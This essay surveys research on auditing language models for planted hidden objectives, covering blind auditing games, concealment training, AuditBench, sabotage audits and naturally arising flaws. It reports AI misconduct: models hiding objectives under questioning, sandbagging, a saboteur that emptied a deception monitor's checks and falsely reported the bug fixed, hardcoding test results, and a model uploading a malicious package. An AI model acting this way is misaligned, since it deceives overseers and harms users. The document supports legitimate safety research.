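Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the best-known blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and marking down answers that tell people to see a doctor.

They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on invented documents that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and left the other five out of this stage.

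After the second stage, the model exploited the other five errors much more often than before, which a model that had merely picked up 47 habits would have no reason to do. It also responded to errors it had just read about. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, including one reporting that reward models favour blocks of computer code. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put its answer in a code block. It followed such reports more often when they concerned reward models than when they concerned other judges, such as mathematicians, so it wasn't just suggestible. Models trained without the invented documents generalised far less.

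At this point the model sometimes revealed its objective when asked to explain itself, so Marks and colleagues also trained it to hide the objective when questioned.

### Four teams

Four teams each had up to three days to audit the model. They began by looking for anything worrying. The plan was then to ask them to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the five held-out errors. A correct report had to trace the habit to known reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them.

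| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Not made in 14 or more | 70 or more |

The key discovery was the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the main sample of training data. Once a team had found these, it could search for more or ask the model about the Oxford study.

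Team 3 could examine the model's internal activity but only queried it, so the main difference between its access and Team 4's was the training data. Team 4 noticed many odd behaviours, and the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But the team could not rule out the more ordinary explanation that the developers had trained each behaviour directly. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

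Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. Some of the clues were also accidental. Team 3 found the documents partly because the language model that wrote them kept reusing the name Carlos Mendoza. The game included no clean model, so its results don't measure how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

### What the autoencoders contributed

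A single researcher solved the game for Team 1. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours, then examined the sparse autoencoder features that were most active on that sentence. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model errors and was most active on the invented documents.

Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler tool could have done this. They had a small, separate language model rank the training texts by how close they were in meaning to the same sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search did not use the audited model, so it could not have revealed anything hidden inside it. The autoencoder may likewise have been finding text about AI behaviour.

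The autoencoder did better when the starting point was an example of the behaviour. In an answer about wedding rings, the model added that gold has atomic number 79, because the documents had taught it that reward models give such details higher scores. The same part of the autoencoder became active, although wedding rings have nothing to do with reward models. Searching the data for examples like this usually failed. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these follow-up tests, and a blind auditor might not have tried the right examples.

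Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to conceal its objective more reliably. Two ways of questioning that had worked on the original model failed almost completely on the new one. An autoencoder that had never seen the invented documents still had a feature that activated when the model exploited several different errors, for example by quoting population figures or recommending films. But the feature also responded to chemistry, and nobody ran a blind audit to test whether an auditor would understand it.

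### Audits without the training data

Outside auditors rarely get training data, so Team 4's failure matters more to them than the other teams' success. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to do better with a different kind of autoencoder. One copy of the model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy reconstructs the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

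AI agents that could read these descriptions sometimes found the original model's objective without its training data, with a success rate of 12% to 15% according to Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents. The researchers had an advantage, because they read the activity at a layer where earlier work had located the concept of reward-model errors. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have chosen the wrong layer.

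In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned, using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours as training examples. With the add-on, the Llama version of the model that tries to please reward models reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never reported that it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would have had a list of behaviours and still needed to work out their cause.

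They also tried it on two sandbagging models from the game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which ten earlier methods had failed to detect the sandbagging. With the add-on, claims of sandbagging appeared in 33% of responses from these models and 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not sandbag. The difference is real, but a single such claim is weak evidence that a model is sandbagging.

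### An AI agent as the auditor

People can play a blind auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human auditors with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model then had weaker concealment training and the other had stronger.

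Before concealment training, the document-trained models disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger form of the training cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

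| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
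| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The method developers used to plant the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. On the latter group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

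The best tool scored 58% overall, but it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. Since all four groups are the same size, it must have averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. Continuing plain text is close to what the document-trained models had practised, which probably explains much of the tool's success.

Shenoy and colleagues' add-on raised the agent's success rate on these models to 59%, while the best other tool in their comparison reached 53%. AuditBench now reports 58% for plain-text continuation, which suggests that the lead is smaller.

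### Correct evidence that doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some tools revealed a planted behaviour when tested alone but did not help the agent find it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Plain-text continuation was a useful tool, but agents never used it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. The helper mainly ensured that many different prompts were tried.

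Tools also produced false leads. A model pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many of their questions tested ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. The agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 37 with Petri's reports.

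Finally, agents sometimes found the right evidence but didn't understand it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by listing a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents followed up with generic questions about puzzles and code. The same tool worked well when the hint was easier to follow up. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, features about regulation and governance raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

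People who looked at heat maps had the same difficulty with traces of a shortcut, even though a trained classifier could detect those traces. A more capable agent would probably use more of the evidence than Haiku 4.5 did, so the gap may already be narrower. But the result is a reason not to judge a tool by whether the answer appears somewhere in its output.

### Three saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, using real records of how its staff use Claude, and added two benign versions. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide.

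An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to read the results and judge the five models. He got all five right, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Some of the evidence was blatant. One saboteur was asked to fix a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for signs of deception, and it emptied the list of signs and reported the problem fixed.

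Working alone, the automated agent caught only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. It had scored most of the incriminating transcripts correctly, but the evidence was lost in the averages and the overall summary. If 10 transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04, which nobody would notice. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

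This audit also produced false leads. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and one filed a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. Bowman didn't call that model a saboteur because he found no second clear example, but a real audit would have had to investigate further. The saboteurs were easier to catch because they also misbehaved in coding work unrelated to Anthropic. The result supports only the narrow conclusion that this audit, with a human reader, would probably detect a model that sabotages openly.

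### Planted flaws and natural ones

All of these results come from deliberately planted flaws, and planting may leave marks that a natural flaw would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 models that had been given narrow extra training. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read the first few words of random web pages, and compared the activity from before and after the extra training. The difference pointed to the training topic even though the pages were unrelated to it. When they amplified this difference in a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a cake recipe.

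An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, though it sometimes weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to plant. The traces therefore seem to come from training on one subject over and over, which is how researchers usually make model organisms.

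Marks and colleagues acknowledge a more obvious weakness in their audit. The training data stated the objective's background in plain English. An objective that arose naturally could instead come from many thousands of slightly skewed rewards, none of which mentions it, in which case searching the data would not reveal it.

Shenoy and colleagues provide some direct evidence that natural flaws would be harder to find. Their add-on normally learns from variants of a clean model and then describes behaviours added later. For two behaviours planted this way, its description was correct in 22% and 26% of responses. When they planted the same behaviours in the starting model before training the add-on, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A flaw from a model's original training resembles the second case because no clean copy exists for comparison.

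Planting a flaw can also make it artificially hard to find. Marks et al. and AuditBench trained their models to resist questioning, but a flaw that arises by accident may not be concealed.

### Flaws that nobody planted

OpenAI's released models mentioned goblins unusually often, a flaw that nobody had planted and that was visible in their answers. Users had complained about an overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked for these to be included in the check. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", almost 80 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

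When OpenAI compared training answers with and without the creature words, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers with them in 76.2% of the datasets. This is weaker evidence than a test with counterfactual pairs, because two answers to the same task can differ in many ways, and the reward may have favoured the goblin answers for being more playful. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI withdrew the personality, which supports the explanation that the reward encouraged them.

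While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned any others. In the Russian case, the prompt included the word "vodka", but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

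The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. A model trained on them can lower its loss by guessing a user's first language from slight hints, so the hints become a proxy for the language of the answer, similar to the proxies in screening models. Finding the faulty data is good evidence for this explanation, although retraining without it would be a firmer test.

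The researchers came closer to a proxy objective with a toy test previously given to OpenAI's o3. When asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 always gave one. When the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's internal activity and converted the edited text back into activity. Odd answers became much more common. This shows that the model relied on its representation of the reward, even though nobody had trained it to do so in this setting. But the behaviour depended on the details of the prompt, and a model could reasonably read a reward formula in its system prompt as an instruction from the developer.

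Anthropic found more serious flaws in 2026 when it investigated real security incidents that Claude models had caused. Two problems recurred: the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were working on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The company had described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports, so its audits had detected the tendencies but not how far they could go. The behaviour would fit either a proxy objective of completing the task regardless of the harm or a mistaken belief that the model was in a simulation. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to change that belief while keeping the task the same.
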